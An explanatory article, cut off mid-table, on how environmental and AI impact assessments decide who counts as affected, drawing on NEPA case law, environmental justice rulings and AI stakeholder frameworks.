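# Deciding who counts as affected when assessing the impacts of an AI system

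## What an impact assessment is and what the word "affected" decides

An impact assessment is a study of how a planned project or system is likely to affect people and their surroundings, ideally finished while the plan can still be changed. Lawmakers first required such studies for the environment. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies since 1970 to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them, and European law has had a similar requirement since 1985. More recently, public bodies and companies have started to assess artificial intelligence systems in a similar way. For example, a benefits office that wants software to flag suspicious claims may have to write down, before using it, whom it could harm and how.

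Both kinds of study depend on an early choice about which people count as affected. That choice determines whose harms assessors measure and whom they consult, and it can determine who is able to take a complaint to court. Agencies, developers and residents have fought over it in environmental cases for more than fifty years. The question is newer for AI, and there is much less of a record to draw on.

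### From screening to the courtroom

Most projects never get a full study, and screening determines which ones do. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *National Environmental Policy Act Review Process* describes three levels of federal review. An agency can apply a categorical exclusion, which covers actions of a kind it has already found harmless as a rule. It can write a short environmental assessment, which ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to go further. Or it can prepare an environmental impact statement, the full written report that the act requires for actions with significant effects.

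The European Union decides partly by list which projects need an assessment. Under *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011, amended in 2014), a motorway always needs one, and so does a new road of four or more lanes that runs for at least 10 kilometres. For smaller roads, national authorities decide case by case or set thresholds. When they decide case by case, they must publish their reasons, whether or not they require an assessment.

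In the next stage, scoping, officials or developers settle which effects, places and people the study will cover. A person who falls outside the scope will probably not appear in any later document unless somebody protests. In the US sequence, which the Department of Energy (2015) drew as a flow chart, the agency announces that it intends to write a statement and then invites the public to take part in scoping. The White House withdrew the government-wide rules behind that chart in 2025, and agencies now follow their own procedures under the statute. Under the European directive, a developer may ask the authority for an opinion on scope, and the authority must consult other public bodies before it answers, but nobody has to consult residents.

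A US agency then publishes a draft statement, collects comments, publishes a final statement and signs a record of decision. In Europe, the developer writes the report with the help of competent experts, and the authority examines it. The report has to describe the likely significant effects, the ways to avoid or reduce them and the reasonable alternatives, and it must include a summary for lay readers. The people entitled to comment get at least 30 days to do so, while all options are still supposed to be open.

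The authority must take the report and the comments into account, explain its conclusion and attach conditions where appropriate. If it has properly studied a serious harm, this directive does not stop it from approving the project that causes that harm. This is a large part of why so many disputes are about whether the study was complete.

Those disputes end up in court, where someone with standing (the right to bring a case) can argue that the assessment left out an effect or a group of people. A US judge who agrees can send the decision back for the agency to redo (remand) and can also cancel it (vacatur). Judges sometimes remand without vacating, and then the approval stays in force while the agency rewrites its study.

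### What an AI impact assessment is

An AI impact assessment is a study of how an AI system may affect people, which an organisation makes before or during use. Older texts call it an algorithmic impact assessment. Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2024), in *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, list more than a dozen frameworks and draw lessons for them from older assessments of privacy, health, the environment and human rights. The main forms are quite different documents:

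- A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the study that Article 35 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires before an organisation uses personal data in ways that put people at high risk.
- A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is the study that Article 27 of the EU AI Act demands of certain deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system, as distinct from the provider that built it.
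- Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool is a questionnaire for federal departments that want to automate decisions.
- Human rights impact assessments, such as the Dutch government's IAMA or the Danish Institute for Human Rights' method for digital activities, measure a system against human rights law.
- Technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42005, and company guides such as Microsoft's from 2022, give organisations a procedure to follow in-house.

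These methods have little of the fixed procedure that environmental law provides. A 2023 review by Stahl and colleagues, summarised by Skoric and colleagues, covered 38 of them. Most looked in some way at effects on the people involved, but some emphasised public disclosure while others served internal compliance. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, surveyed European and US laws and found that companies may consult affected groups but mostly do not have to, and that the results often stay unpublished. Without consultation or publication, outsiders have no draft to comment on and no deadline for comments, and they may not know that an assessment exists.

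### Three lists under one word

When people argue about who is "affected", they can mean the people whose harms the assessors study, those the authority informs and consults, or those who may sue. The European Union's directive deals with these groups in separate articles.

Assessors must study direct and indirect effects on "population and human health", and no article limits how far from the site an affected person may live. The people a study covers are its affected population. The right to comment belongs to the "public concerned", meaning people who are affected or likely to be affected by the decision, or who have an interest in it. Environmental organisations that meet national requirements are included automatically. To go to court, a member of the public concerned also needs a sufficient interest or, in some countries, the impairment of a right.

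Suppose a regional government plans a 12-kilometre, four-lane road past a village. Under the directive the lists might come out like this, with the details depending on national law:

| Who | Do assessors study harm to them? | Does the authority inform and consult them? | Can they sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a house beside the route | Yes | Yes | Very likely |
| Pupils at a school 3 km away, on a street that drivers will use to reach the new junction | Only if the traffic forecast extends to that street | Only if a notice reaches their parents | Only if a court accepts their interest or right |
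| National bird-protection association | No, though assessors study the birds | Yes, automatically | Yes, automatically |
| Families who will move into an estate that the road makes possible | Perhaps, as a forecast | No | No |

The pupils are the easiest to miss. The directive lets each country choose how to give notice, and its example is "bill posting within a certain radius", alongside local newspapers and a web portal. A radius around the route leaves out a street that fills with traffic because of a junction somewhere else. The future families are missed because harm to them is a downstream effect, which arises later or elsewhere through activities that the project makes possible, and nobody can notify them yet.

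The directive also uses the phrase "the public concerned" to decide who gets a hearing and who can sue, so an official who reads it narrowly denies people both. The study of harms doesn't depend on that phrase, so an assessor could carefully measure the exhaust at the school gate while no one tells the parents.

Even when a study covers the right people, its findings depend on two further choices. The first is whether to count cumulative effects. If the village already lies beside a quarry and a railway, what matters to residents is the road's noise and dust added to what they live with now. The second is which comparison population to use. US assessments have often included an environmental justice analysis to determine whether harm falls disproportionately on minority or poor communities. The agency compares the affected population with a wider one, such as the county. A poor village looks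 ordinary in a poor county but may not when compared with the whole state.

### Ranking people by power, legitimacy and urgency

Writers on AI tend to say "stakeholder" where environmental lawyers say "affected", and "stakeholder" is the broader term. *AI Sustainability in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, counts as stakeholders the individuals or groups who have interests or rights that an organisation's decisions may affect, who have power over those decisions, or whose characteristics put them at an advantage or make them vulnerable. That definition includes the software vendor and the minister. *Who's at stake?* (Taylor, Vollmer and colleagues, 2025), a study of 194 UK government documents on technology policy, describes the term as a marker for engagement beyond government and the technology companies. But an official could keep a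 promise to "consult stakeholders" without speaking to anyone the system scores.

Since no one can consult everybody, assessors rank. One well-known way of doing so comes from management research. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, wanted to explain which people managers pay attention to, and proposed three attributes:

- Power: the party can impose its will on the organisation.
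- Legitimacy: others regard the party's claim as proper.
- Urgency: the claim needs attention now, because delay would be costly or because the matter is critical to the party.

A party without power, legitimacy or urgency is not a stakeholder. A party with one of these attributes gets a little attention, a party with two gets more, and a party with all three gets the highest priority. Of the seven possible combinations, the one that matters most for impact assessment is legitimacy and urgency without power, which Mitchell and colleagues call "dependent". Their example is the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. Local residents had legitimate and urgent claims but little means of enforcing them, so they relied on more powerful parties, such as the state government and the courts, to act for them.

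The test describes what managers do. A developer who uses it to decide whom to consult turns that habit into a rule, and under that rule people without power always lack at least one attribute. In practice they may also seem to lack urgency, because people who have not heard of a project make no claims, and a manager is unlikely to see urgency where nobody is complaining.

Several later schemes try to fix this. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024), a study from an Indian legal think tank and a research centre at IIT Madras, keeps the three attributes and adds a fourth from later work, harm, which is how badly the project could damage the party's interests. Its example is software that helps general pathologists diagnose cancer. Doctors and data scientists qualify through power and legitimacy, and patients qualify because a wrong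 output could threaten their lives. Jauhar and colleagues concede that all these labels are subjective and that powerful parties will get into the process whatever the criteria are. Leslie and colleagues use a test close to the 1997 one but widen legitimacy to cover rights and vulnerabilities, and a person counts if they meet any one of the three conditions.

As Kaminski and Malgieri describe it, the Danish Institute for Human Rights' method replaces the single ranking with a chart that has two axes, one for each party's influence over the project and one for the project's impact on them. A person with no influence and a great deal to lose stands out in one corner, whereas the 1997 test would have ranked them low. This looks like the better tool for an impact assessment, but somebody still has to decide whom to put on the chart. Kaminski and Malgieri treat that as the harder problem. Having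 government choose has drawbacks, but if the law stays vague, the company or agency under assessment chooses.

### Why AI makes the question harder

Noise and exhaust decrease with distance, so someone assessing a road can start from its route on a map and work outwards. An AI system usually has no such starting point. It can affect people anywhere, through a record in a dataset or a decision that someone bases on its output.

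A person can be affected by a record about someone else. Kaminski and Malgieri point out that companies can draw inferences from the data one person shares and use them to profile many others, and that a person who sends DNA to a testing firm exposes relatives who agreed to nothing. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) describe "secondary stakeholders", who influence AI systems and are influenced by them; one type is the reluctant data contributor. Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, add that a person can be at risk because they depend on someone else who makes the choices about a system, as patients depend on a hospital that sets the threshold at which a diagnostic tool raises an alarm. Some people feel the effects without using the system or receiving a score from it, like the children of a claimant whose benefits stop after a fraud model flags the file. They are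 usually called indirect stakeholders.

People are also slower to notice that an AI system has affected them than that a construction project has. A job applicant rejected by an automated filter sees the rejection but not the filter. Kaminski and Malgieri note that many people do not know they belong to a group that a profiling system treats differently. In environmental cases, a complaint from someone left out of the assessment can expose a badly drawn boundary, but with AI systems that complaint may come late or never.

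Place still helps identify who is affected by some systems. When Baltimore's police used aerial surveillance, a federal appeals court could consider its effect on majority-Black neighbourhoods because the cameras were over them. Colorado's statute on government use of facial recognition goes further, taking its definition of a "disproportionately impacted community" from the state's environmental justice rules. One way to qualify is to be a census block group where more than 40% of households are low-income, belong to a minority or carry heavy housing costs. That definition may work reasonably well for street cameras. It is much less useful for searches of a photo database, where a false match can fall on anyone whose picture is in the file.

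## How US courts first limited which effects count, 1970 to 1989

Unlike Colorado's lawmakers, Congress did not specify which communities it had in mind when it passed NEPA. Section 102(2)(C), the source of the duty to prepare impact statements, requires every federal agency to attach a "detailed statement" to any proposal for major federal action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". In it, the responsible official must describe the proposal's environmental impact, the harm that would be unavoidable if it went ahead, the alternatives, how short-term uses of the environment relate to its long-term productivity, and which resources the project would permanently use up.

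The text mentions people only in the word "human". It doesn't specify whose surroundings count or how far from the site an agency has to look. Before writing, the official must consult other federal agencies that have authority or expertise over the effects, but the section doesn't require anyone to consult the people who live there. The act also doesn't give anybody an express right to sue, so opponents of a project have had to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which federal courts review agency decisions.

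Justice Thurgood Marshall of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in 1976 that the vaguely worded National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) seemed designed as "a catalyst for development of a 'common law' of NEPA", which judges would work out case by case. Judges did so, and the Supreme Court mostly contributed limits between 1972 and 1989.

### Using a place and caring about it

One of those limits came from a lawsuit filed in 1969, before NEPA became law. The Sierra Club, a conservation organisation with about 78,000 members, sued over a $35 million ski resort that Walt Disney's company planned for Mineral King, a remote valley in California's Sierra Nevada. The Forest Service had approved the plan, which included motels, restaurants and parking for 14,000 visitors a day. A new 20-mile highway to the resort would cross part of Sequoia National Park. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the Club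 could challenge the approval only if the decision left it "adversely affected or aggrieved".

In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that the Sierra Club lacked standing to sue. The majority accepted that spoiled scenery can be an injury, even when many people share it, but held that whoever sues must "be himself among the injured". Only people who used Mineral King Valley or Sequoia National Park would feel the harm directly, and the Club had not claimed that its members used either.

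Other conservation groups told the Court that the Club ran regular camping trips to the area, but the Club chose not to rely on them. It wanted judges to let it sue because of its long record of concern for the mountains. Justice Potter Stewart replied that judges would then have no objective basis for refusing a suit from any other group, however small, or any individual citizen with the same sincere interest.

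So for the purpose of suing, "affected" came to mean something close to "uses the place". A hiker from the other side of the country could qualify without living nearby. Justice William Douglas, in dissent, wanted to let valleys and rivers sue in their own names, with the people who know them as spokesmen. Justice Harry Blackmun would have let any organisation with a proven and dedicated interest sue. He also pointed out that people who lived near Mineral King were unlikely to sue because they would expect to earn money from visitors, and that they might regret the resort only after it was built. Any rule that leaves complaints to those with a direct stake has this weakness.

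The requirement was easy to meet in practice, though. The Club only had to name members who visited the valley, and once in court it could argue on behalf of the general public. It amended its complaint, and Disney never built the resort.

### Projects that add up

*Morton* dealt with who may sue but left open how much an agency has to study. That question arose in the early 1970s on the Northern Great Plains, where mining companies and utilities wanted to develop coal across parts of Wyoming, Montana and the Dakotas. The Interior Department controlled much of the coal. It wrote impact statements for particular mining plans, including a six-volume statement on projects in the Powder River Basin, and another for its national leasing programme. The Sierra Club and other groups wanted a statement for the whole region, because they expected the mines together to reduce its water supply, pollute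 its air and bring in more people and industry.

An appeals court partly sided with the plaintiffs. It thought the department was "contemplating" a regional plan, and it devised a test for when an agency must start writing an impact statement. Judges would consider how likely the plan was and how soon it might take effect, how much information existed, which options were being lost and how severe the effects would be. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected this test. Justice Lewis Powell held that the duty arises when someone makes a proposal, and nobody had proposed a plan for the region. He reasoned that without one, no one could predict how much mining there would be, so there would be nothing definite to analyse in a regional statement.

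Powell did agree with the groups that when several coal proposals with a "cumulative or synergistic" impact on a region are pending before an agency at the same time, the agency must consider their consequences together. But the agency decides how large the region is, and a court can overrule it only if the choice is arbitrary.

The groups argued that each new mine would leave less water for other mines in the region. The department answered that the region had many separate aquifers and that few mines, existing or proposed, lay within 50 miles of another. A boundary drawn around each drainage basin would leave out part of the damage to a rancher's well if the groups were right, but nobody who mattered if the department was. The justices left the question to the department's experts and added that practical limits might justify the smaller area even if the effects did cross from one basin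 to the next.

*Kleppe* also does not oblige an agency to count projects that are only being contemplated. If five mines will eventually draw on one aquifer and all five applications are pending together, the agency has to add up their effects. If the applications arrive two years apart, the first study covers one mine, and the fifth treats four working mines as part of the existing environment. The ranchers who share the aquifer would get a full account of their losses only when most of the mines were already running. Powell saw no great difficulty with this, since approving one mine did not commit the government to approving the next.

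Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, objected to waiting for a formal proposal. The government estimated that a regional statement would take more than three years to write. He argued that an agency that starts late will therefore break the law, and that a court can then only order a study of a decision that officials have already made and will want to defend. *NEPA Off the Top* (1976), a commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter, criticized the Court for undercutting efforts to bring environmental concerns into policy making through broad, programme-wide statements.

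Two years later the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that NEPA had created, issued regulations for all federal agencies that filled in much of what the statute had left out. They required the agency in charge to hold scoping early and in the open. It had to invite the affected federal, state and local agencies, any affected Indian tribe, the party proposing the project, and "other interested persons", including people who might oppose the project on environmental grounds.

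That list is much wider than the one in *Morton*. An interested person did not have to show an injury or live within any set distance, so someone who could not sue could still ask the agency to study a harm. But the invitation could reach only people the agency thought of or who read its notices. Scoping also let officials drop issues they judged insignificant, so a resident could attend, raise a worry and then find it missing from the draft.

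The same regulations defined cumulative impact, and almost every part of the definition made the study larger:

- Assessors start with the increment, meaning what the proposed action itself adds to the impact on the environment.
- They add this to the impact of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions. *Kleppe* had required agencies to combine only proposals that were pending at the same time.
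- It makes no difference who carries out those other actions. A private quarry counts, and so does a county road, even if the federal agency has no power over either.
- Actions that are minor on their own can be significant together over a period of time, so an agency cannot dismiss a project just because it adds little.

However, the council did not say how far away or how far into the future assessors had to look, and the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" left much open to dispute. The White House deleted the definition in 2020, the first of several reversals.

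The Council on Environmental Quality described the human environment as the natural and physical environment and people's relationship with it, so effects on people counted through their surroundings. Under its definition, social or economic effects alone could not trigger an environmental impact statement. It was less clear what an agency should do about harm with a psychological cause.

### Fear near Three Mile Island

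On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. No dangerous radiation escaped, but the governor recommended that pregnant women and small children leave, and many residents left their homes for several days. The plant's other reactor, TMI-1, was offline for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the owner to keep it shut until the commission had decided whether it could run safely.

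A residents' association called People Against Nuclear Energy asked the NRC to consider how a restart would affect people nearby. Its members reported anxiety, a sense of helplessness, skin rashes and aggravated ulcers, which they argued the restart would worsen. They also feared that their towns would struggle to attract doctors, teachers and businesses if the reactor reopened. The NRC declined to hear evidence on either claim. In 1982 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC had to consider the psychological harm because NEPA gives psychological health the same recognition as other aspects of human health, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of *People Against Nuclear Energy v. NRC* (1982).

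The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). All parties agreed that NEPA can cover effects on health, including mental health. But Justice William Rehnquist thought the appeals court had overlooked that Congress set out to protect health by protecting the physical environment. In his reading, an effect counts only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in that environment. He compared this to proximate cause, the rule in accident law that a person is not liable for every remote consequence of an act.

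Rehnquist explained the test with two hypothetical cases. In one, the government sets such strict standards for hospitals that many close, and sick people can no longer afford care. Some may die, but NEPA requires no statement because the harm does not follow from a change in the physical environment. In the other, people elsewhere in the country become ill with worry about relatives who live near the reactor. The restart is a physical event, and they would not be ill without it, but their illness is too remote from the restart to count.

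The residents argued that the restart would create a risk of an accident, and that perceiving this risk would make them ill. Rehnquist reasoned that a risk is by definition "unrealized in the physical world", so their claim failed because it depended on something that was not an environmental effect. The claim about the towns failed with it.

The hospital example is easier to defend, since the statute is about the environment. It also shows how little of NEPA's test would carry over to AI. If a benefits office's software wrongly stops someone's payments, the harm may be severe even though no air, land or water has changed. A law on AI could borrow the idea of a reasonably close cause, but it would have to drop the requirement of a physical change.

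The example of the relatives supports the argument less well. It seems to depend on distance, but the court left fear of a risk out of the study entirely, so it treated the fears of people living beside the cooling towers the same way as those of a cousin in another state.

The more serious objection is that the ruling put real harm outside the study. Rehnquist accepted that risk can cause stress, that stress can become serious illness, and that the damage the residents feared could occur. He treated the effects of an accident itself as "an entirely different case", and the NRC had studied several possible accidents. If engineers put the chance of another serious accident at one in 10,000 a year, and doctors expected several hundred people to fall ill from anxiety in the first year after a restart, the study would cover illnesses from the unlikely accident but could leave out the illnesses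 doctors expected. A larger number of anxious patients would not change this, because Rehnquist held that "the gravity of harm does not change its character".

Rehnquist's practical reasons were stronger. Neighbours had already sued over a jail, a job-training centre and a low-income housing project, arguing that the risk of crime was an environmental effect. If distress counted, people who disliked their future neighbours could present that dislike as damage to their health, and officials would have to sort genuine illness from political disagreement. Agencies would also need psychiatric expertise unrelated to their usual work. He wanted such disputes settled through politics.

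The appeals court had tried to avoid the problem with a narrower rule, stressing that the harm was severe and followed a "unique and traumatic" accident. Such a rule might have worked, for example if it had required medical evidence, but judges would still have had to decide whose fear was severe enough to count.

Brennan joined the opinion but added that psychological injury counts when it comes from the direct sensory impact of a physical change. In his view, the study may include a resident kept awake by the plant's noise, but it excludes one kept awake by fear.

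Lawyers disagreed about the decision. Volger (1984), in *The Supreme Court as Guardian of the Environment*, argued that excluding public fear made the law a better tool for protecting the physical environment. Dougherty (1983) found no serious fault with the outcome but thought the opinion left questions unresolved. He read the act's history and the earlier cases as giving health the highest priority. The commission allowed TMI-1 to restart in 1985.

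### A complete study of a harmful project

Meanwhile, the 1978 regulations were changing what agencies wrote in their impact statements. That year a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain above the sparsely populated Methow Valley in Washington State. The Forest Service compared five levels of development, from no resort to one with 16 lifts, and considered effects well beyond the slopes, as the regulations required. It found that the resort itself would have no measurable effect on air quality. But traffic and wood-stove smoke from new homes on private land would push the valley's air below state standards even without a resort, and each larger version of the project would make it worse.

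The other worry was the valley's mule deer. The state game department estimated that more than 30,000 used the area and that the project could halve their number, costing local business over $3 million a year. The Forest Service expected their number to fall by perhaps 15%. In its study, the service listed ways of reducing the project's damage, such as zoning and limits on wood stoves, but most of these were up to the county or the state, and the service called them conceptual. In 1984 it decided to permit a resort for 8,200 skiers at a time.

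An appeals court found the study inadequate. It held that NEPA obliges agencies to act against the harm they predict, so the Forest Service needed a developed plan for doing so before it granted the permit. The court also required a "worst case analysis" if the service could not get good information about the deer. Mandelker (1989) writes in *NEPA Alive and Well* that environmental groups awaited the Supreme Court's decision with some concern because the Court had not been especially favorable to the act.

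In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that NEPA prescribes a process and does not dictate results. Other laws may forbid a harmful project, but NEPA allows even an unwise decision if the agency is informed when it makes it. The agency must discuss ways to reduce the damage in enough detail for a fair evaluation, but it need not adopt any of them. Stevens added that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer in the herd, as long as it had followed the procedure.

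Stevens did think the procedure was worth having. A study makes an agency notice effects before it has committed money, and publishing a draft lets the public respond. Both benefits depend on the study covering the right effects and people.

After *Robertson*, an opponent could no longer win under NEPA by showing that a project would do too much harm, only by showing that the agency had failed to study some harm properly. Lawyers therefore have good reason to present an objection to a project as a gap in the agency's study, and agencies have good reason either to study everything or to argue that they did not have to study the missing effect. This makes the earlier limits more important, because leaving out an effect the act does not cover, such as the fear around Three Mile Island, is not a gap. Even a challenger who does find a gap usually wins only a better study, after which the agency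 can make the same decision again.

Deer hunters in the Methow Valley could not point to an omission in the Forest Service's analysis, because the agency had reported the state's much higher estimate of deer losses alongside its own. NEPA required it to do nothing more for them before approving the resort.

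## Measuring who lives near a project, 1994 to 2007

In February 1994 President Bill Clinton issued Executive Order 12898, which required federal agencies to look for and deal with any "disproportionately high and adverse" effects of their work on the health or surroundings of poor people and minorities. In an accompanying memorandum, he told agencies to use the studies that NEPA already required, and to cover economic and social effects as well. The order did not forbid any project or give anyone a right to sue. President Donald Trump rescinded it in 2025, and the Conservation Law Foundation (2025) objected after the White House told agencies to drop the analysis from their studies.

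To comply, an agency had to decide who was affected, measure what share of them were poor or belonged to a minority, and judge whether that share was high. The order included no instructions for any of these steps.

### The 50 percent line

The Council on Environmental Quality issued guidance three years later, in *Environmental Justice Guidance Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997). An appendix, written by a working group of agencies, defined the order's main terms. An affected area contains a minority population if more than 50 percent of its residents belong to minorities, or if the minority share is "meaningfully greater" than the share in the general population or in some other suitable area.

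Unlike the 50 percent test, the other test needs a comparison population, and the working group didn't say which one to use or how large a gap is meaningful. A neighbourhood that is 35 percent minority would probably meet the test when compared with a county that is 15 percent minority, but not with one that is 33 percent. The *Guide for Environmental Justice Analysis with the EIAP*, written for the US Air Force's environmental reviews, made the comparison a step in a flow chart, in which analysts check whether a census tract's percentage is higher than that of a wider "community of comparison".

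The choice of area also affects the 50 percent test. Suppose a settlement of 500 people, 90 percent of them minority, lies beside a planned plant, and the census tract around it has another 4,500 residents, 10 percent of them minority. The settlement alone is far above 50 percent, but the whole tract, including the settlement, is only 18 percent minority. The working group saw this problem and asked agencies to choose a unit that does not artificially dilute or inflate the minority population, but agencies still made the choice.

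Besides setting percentages, the guidance allowed agencies to treat a scattered group, such as migrant workers, as a community if its members shared the same exposure. The order also asked agencies to collect information on people who live off fish or game. A polluted river may harm these people even if they don't live beside it. For scoping, the Council on Environmental Quality suggested looking for people through churches, tenants' groups, legal aid offices and clinics, and warned that the relevant public could change during a study. It called the definitions a starting point and said there was no standard formula.

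An agency that found a disproportionate harm did not have to stop the project, just as the Forest Service had not had to refuse the ski resort even though deer might be lost. The agency was supposed to pay closer attention to alternatives, ways of reducing the harm, and what the affected community wanted.

### The road between Forest Grove and Center Springs

The first serious test of the order in a nuclear licensing case came from Claiborne Parish in northern Louisiana, where Louisiana Energy Services wanted to build a uranium enrichment plant. Henderson, Bailey and Mendy, in an article on the case, describe it as the first privately owned plant of its kind in the United States. The 442-acre site lay between Forest Grove, which freed slaves had founded at the end of the Civil War, and Center Springs. About 250 people lived in the two communities, about 97 percent of them Black. Parish Road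 39 ran through the site and connected the communities, whose two churches, 1.1 miles apart, shared a minister.

The plan was to move the road to make room for the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted more than 110 letters that raised the plant's effect on the two communities. A local group, Citizens Against Nuclear Trash, took the matter to a hearing before a licensing board of three administrative judges. Because the commission was an independent agency, the president had only asked it to follow the order, but its chairman had promised to do so. The board treated that promise as binding on the agency's staff, although it held that the residents had no right to enforce it themselves.

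The commission's staff had considered the neighbours in its impact statement. It accepted that people closest to the plant would get the most noise and traffic, and the most uranium in their air and water. But it took "high and adverse" to mean significant, for example above a regulatory limit, and it expected every release to stay below the limits. It therefore concluded that Forest Grove and Center Springs would bear a greater burden than other places, but not a disproportionately high and adverse one.

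That reasoning works for radiation, where a limit exists, but not for moving a road. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Louisiana Energy Services, L.P.* (1997), the board found that the statement had not properly dealt with the effect of relocating one. A detour that takes a driver a minute takes much longer on foot, and more than 31 percent of Black residents in the parish lived in households without a car. The board also found that the staff had not adequately examined the plant's effect on property values in the two communities. Both effects depended on facts about the people there, which the staff could not have learned from a table of emission limits.

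The residents lost on another point. The worst accident the staff considered was a fire that ruptured a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, and the statement listed how much uranium a person might take in at various distances. It didn't match those distances to the places where people lived. The board thought doing so would have been more informative but judged the discussion "minimally adequate", partly because a licence condition would limit the fuel that could feed such a fire.

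The board gave most of its attention to how the company had found the site. Robert Bullard, a sociologist who testified for the residents, presented figures on the people living within a mile of each candidate:

| Stage of the search | Sites | Average Black share within one mile |
|---|---|---|
| Sites seriously considered | 78 | 28% |
| After the first cuts | 37 | 37% |
| Finalists in Claiborne Parish | 6 | 65% |
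| Chosen site | 1 | 97% |

The company's witnesses answered that race had played no part and that the search favoured large rural sites, which in that region tend to have Black neighbours. The board calculated that roughly 45 percent of the parish's rural population was Black, so the preference for rural sites could explain only part of the rise.

There was also evidence about how the company's consultant had counted people. One criterion favoured sites with few residents within two miles. The consultant drove through Forest Grove, saw some boarded-up houses, estimated that at most ten people lived there and gave the site nine points out of ten. He gave a rival site beside Lake Claiborne seven, explaining in his deposition that this was partly because local people would not want the plant near their "pride and joy". The company later had the houses counted and found about 70 people within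 two miles of the chosen site and 140 around the lake site. By that count he had missed most of the people near the chosen site, although the count seems to support his ranking of the two sites. The board distrusted the count because many lake houses were second homes and the usual multiplier of 2.8 people per house undercounts minority households.

A similar mistake affected consultation. The company gave great weight to community support, but by "community" it meant Homer, a town five miles away whose leaders could welcome the jobs. Forest Grove and Center Springs, the communities beside the plant, had no representatives in the town's government or on the development foundation that the company dealt with.

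The board held that the evidence of discrimination was strong enough to require a thorough investigation by the staff, though it did not find that the company had discriminated. It refused the licence in the meantime. The company and the commission's own staff both appealed. In April 1998 the commissioners reversed the order for an investigation but upheld part of the ruling and sent the case back (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Reverses Licensing Board Requirement for Staff Inquiry into Alleged Racial Discrimination*, 1998). They reasoned that NEPA concerns environmental effects and is not a means of investigating racial motives. The staff still had to examine how the road and the fall in property values would affect the two communities, including harms that become apparent only when the residents' circumstances are considered.

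This left a workable division. Residents could insist that the study describe the harm without having to prove that anyone had intended it, which is very hard to do. But nobody had to explain why each round of the search had moved closer to Black neighbourhoods. The company withdrew its application later that month and eventually got a licence for a plant in New Mexico.

### Whom to compare with at Logan airport

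Unlike in Claiborne, where almost any comparison would have shown a disparity, the result in Boston depended on the comparison population. In 2002 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a new runway at Logan airport, which has dense residential neighbourhoods on three sides. The agency's impact statement predicted that the runway would reduce the number of people exposed to the worst noise but, in one scenario, slightly raise the number exposed to significant noise.

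The FAA found that minorities made up 34 percent of the people who would live with significant noise. Because that was below 50 percent, a disparity could be shown only by comparing it with the minority share of a reference population. The agency used the entire population of the cities and towns that contained the noisy area, including all of Suffolk County, where the minority share was 48 percent. By that comparison, minorities would bear a smaller share of the noise than their share of the population.

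The City of Boston objected that the comparison was biased. It wanted the FAA to use the greater Boston metropolitan area, the airport's core service area. If 20 percent of people in that wider region belonged to minorities, for example, the same 34 percent would look like a disproportionate share of the noise.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Communities Against Runway Expansion, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2004). The executive order ruled out enforcement in court, but the court held that it could review the analysis because the FAA had chosen to put it in its NEPA study, and judges can review anything in such a study under the Administrative Procedure Act. It found the method "reasonable and adequately explained" because the FAA wanted to compare people who would hear more noise with people who might conceivably have heard it, and aircraft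 noise is significant only near the airport. The court left the choice among reasonable methods to the agency.

The FAA asked whether the noise fell unfairly among the airport's possible neighbours, and its logic is sound for that question. Boston asked whether the people who live with the noise resemble the people who use the airport, which is just as sensible and arguably closer to what most people mean by a fair share. The FAA's comparison can't be used to answer that question, for the same reason that a poor village looks ordinary in a poor county.

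The court added that minorities would also make up 34 percent of the people exposed to significant noise without the runway. This comparison is a reasonable way to isolate what a project changes, but it has the same weakness as the approach to coal mines in *Kleppe*. An existing inequality becomes the baseline, and each new project passes as long as it keeps the proportions the same.

The FAA's noise maps also helped determine who could sue. Two members of the residents' group first told the court only that they lived near Logan, which was not enough for standing. Two others cited the agency's predictions that their block or neighbourhood would get noisier, and the court found that they had standing. Anyone outside the mapped area would have needed other evidence.

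The test leaves agencies a lot of room, but they must give a reason for their choices. In 2021 the same court faulted an energy regulator for not justifying why it stopped its analysis at two miles.

### Counting the people inside a circle

An agency that has chosen a one-mile radius around a site must still work out who lives inside the circle, normally from census data. The Census Bureau publishes its figures for areas whose boundaries do not match the circle, such as tracts, which usually have a few thousand residents, and smaller block groups.

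The simplest method counts only the people in the host tract, the one that contains the site. Another draws a circle around the site and counts everyone in every tract the circle touches. A third, areal apportionment, multiplies each tract's population by the share of its area inside the circle. If a quarter of a tract's land is inside, the analyst counts a quarter of its people and assumes they have the same racial mix as the whole tract.

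In a hypothetical example, a circle around a site covers all or part of three tracts. Tract A contains the site and lies wholly inside the circle. It has 4,000 residents, 30 percent of them minority. Tract B has half its area inside the circle and 6,000 residents, 90 percent of them minority. Tract C has a tenth of its area inside and 5,000 residents, 20 percent of them minority.

| Method | People counted | Minority residents | Minority share |
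|---|---|---|---|
| Host tract only | 4,000 (A) | 1,200 | 30% |
| Every tract touched | 15,000 (A, B and C) | 7,600 | 51% |
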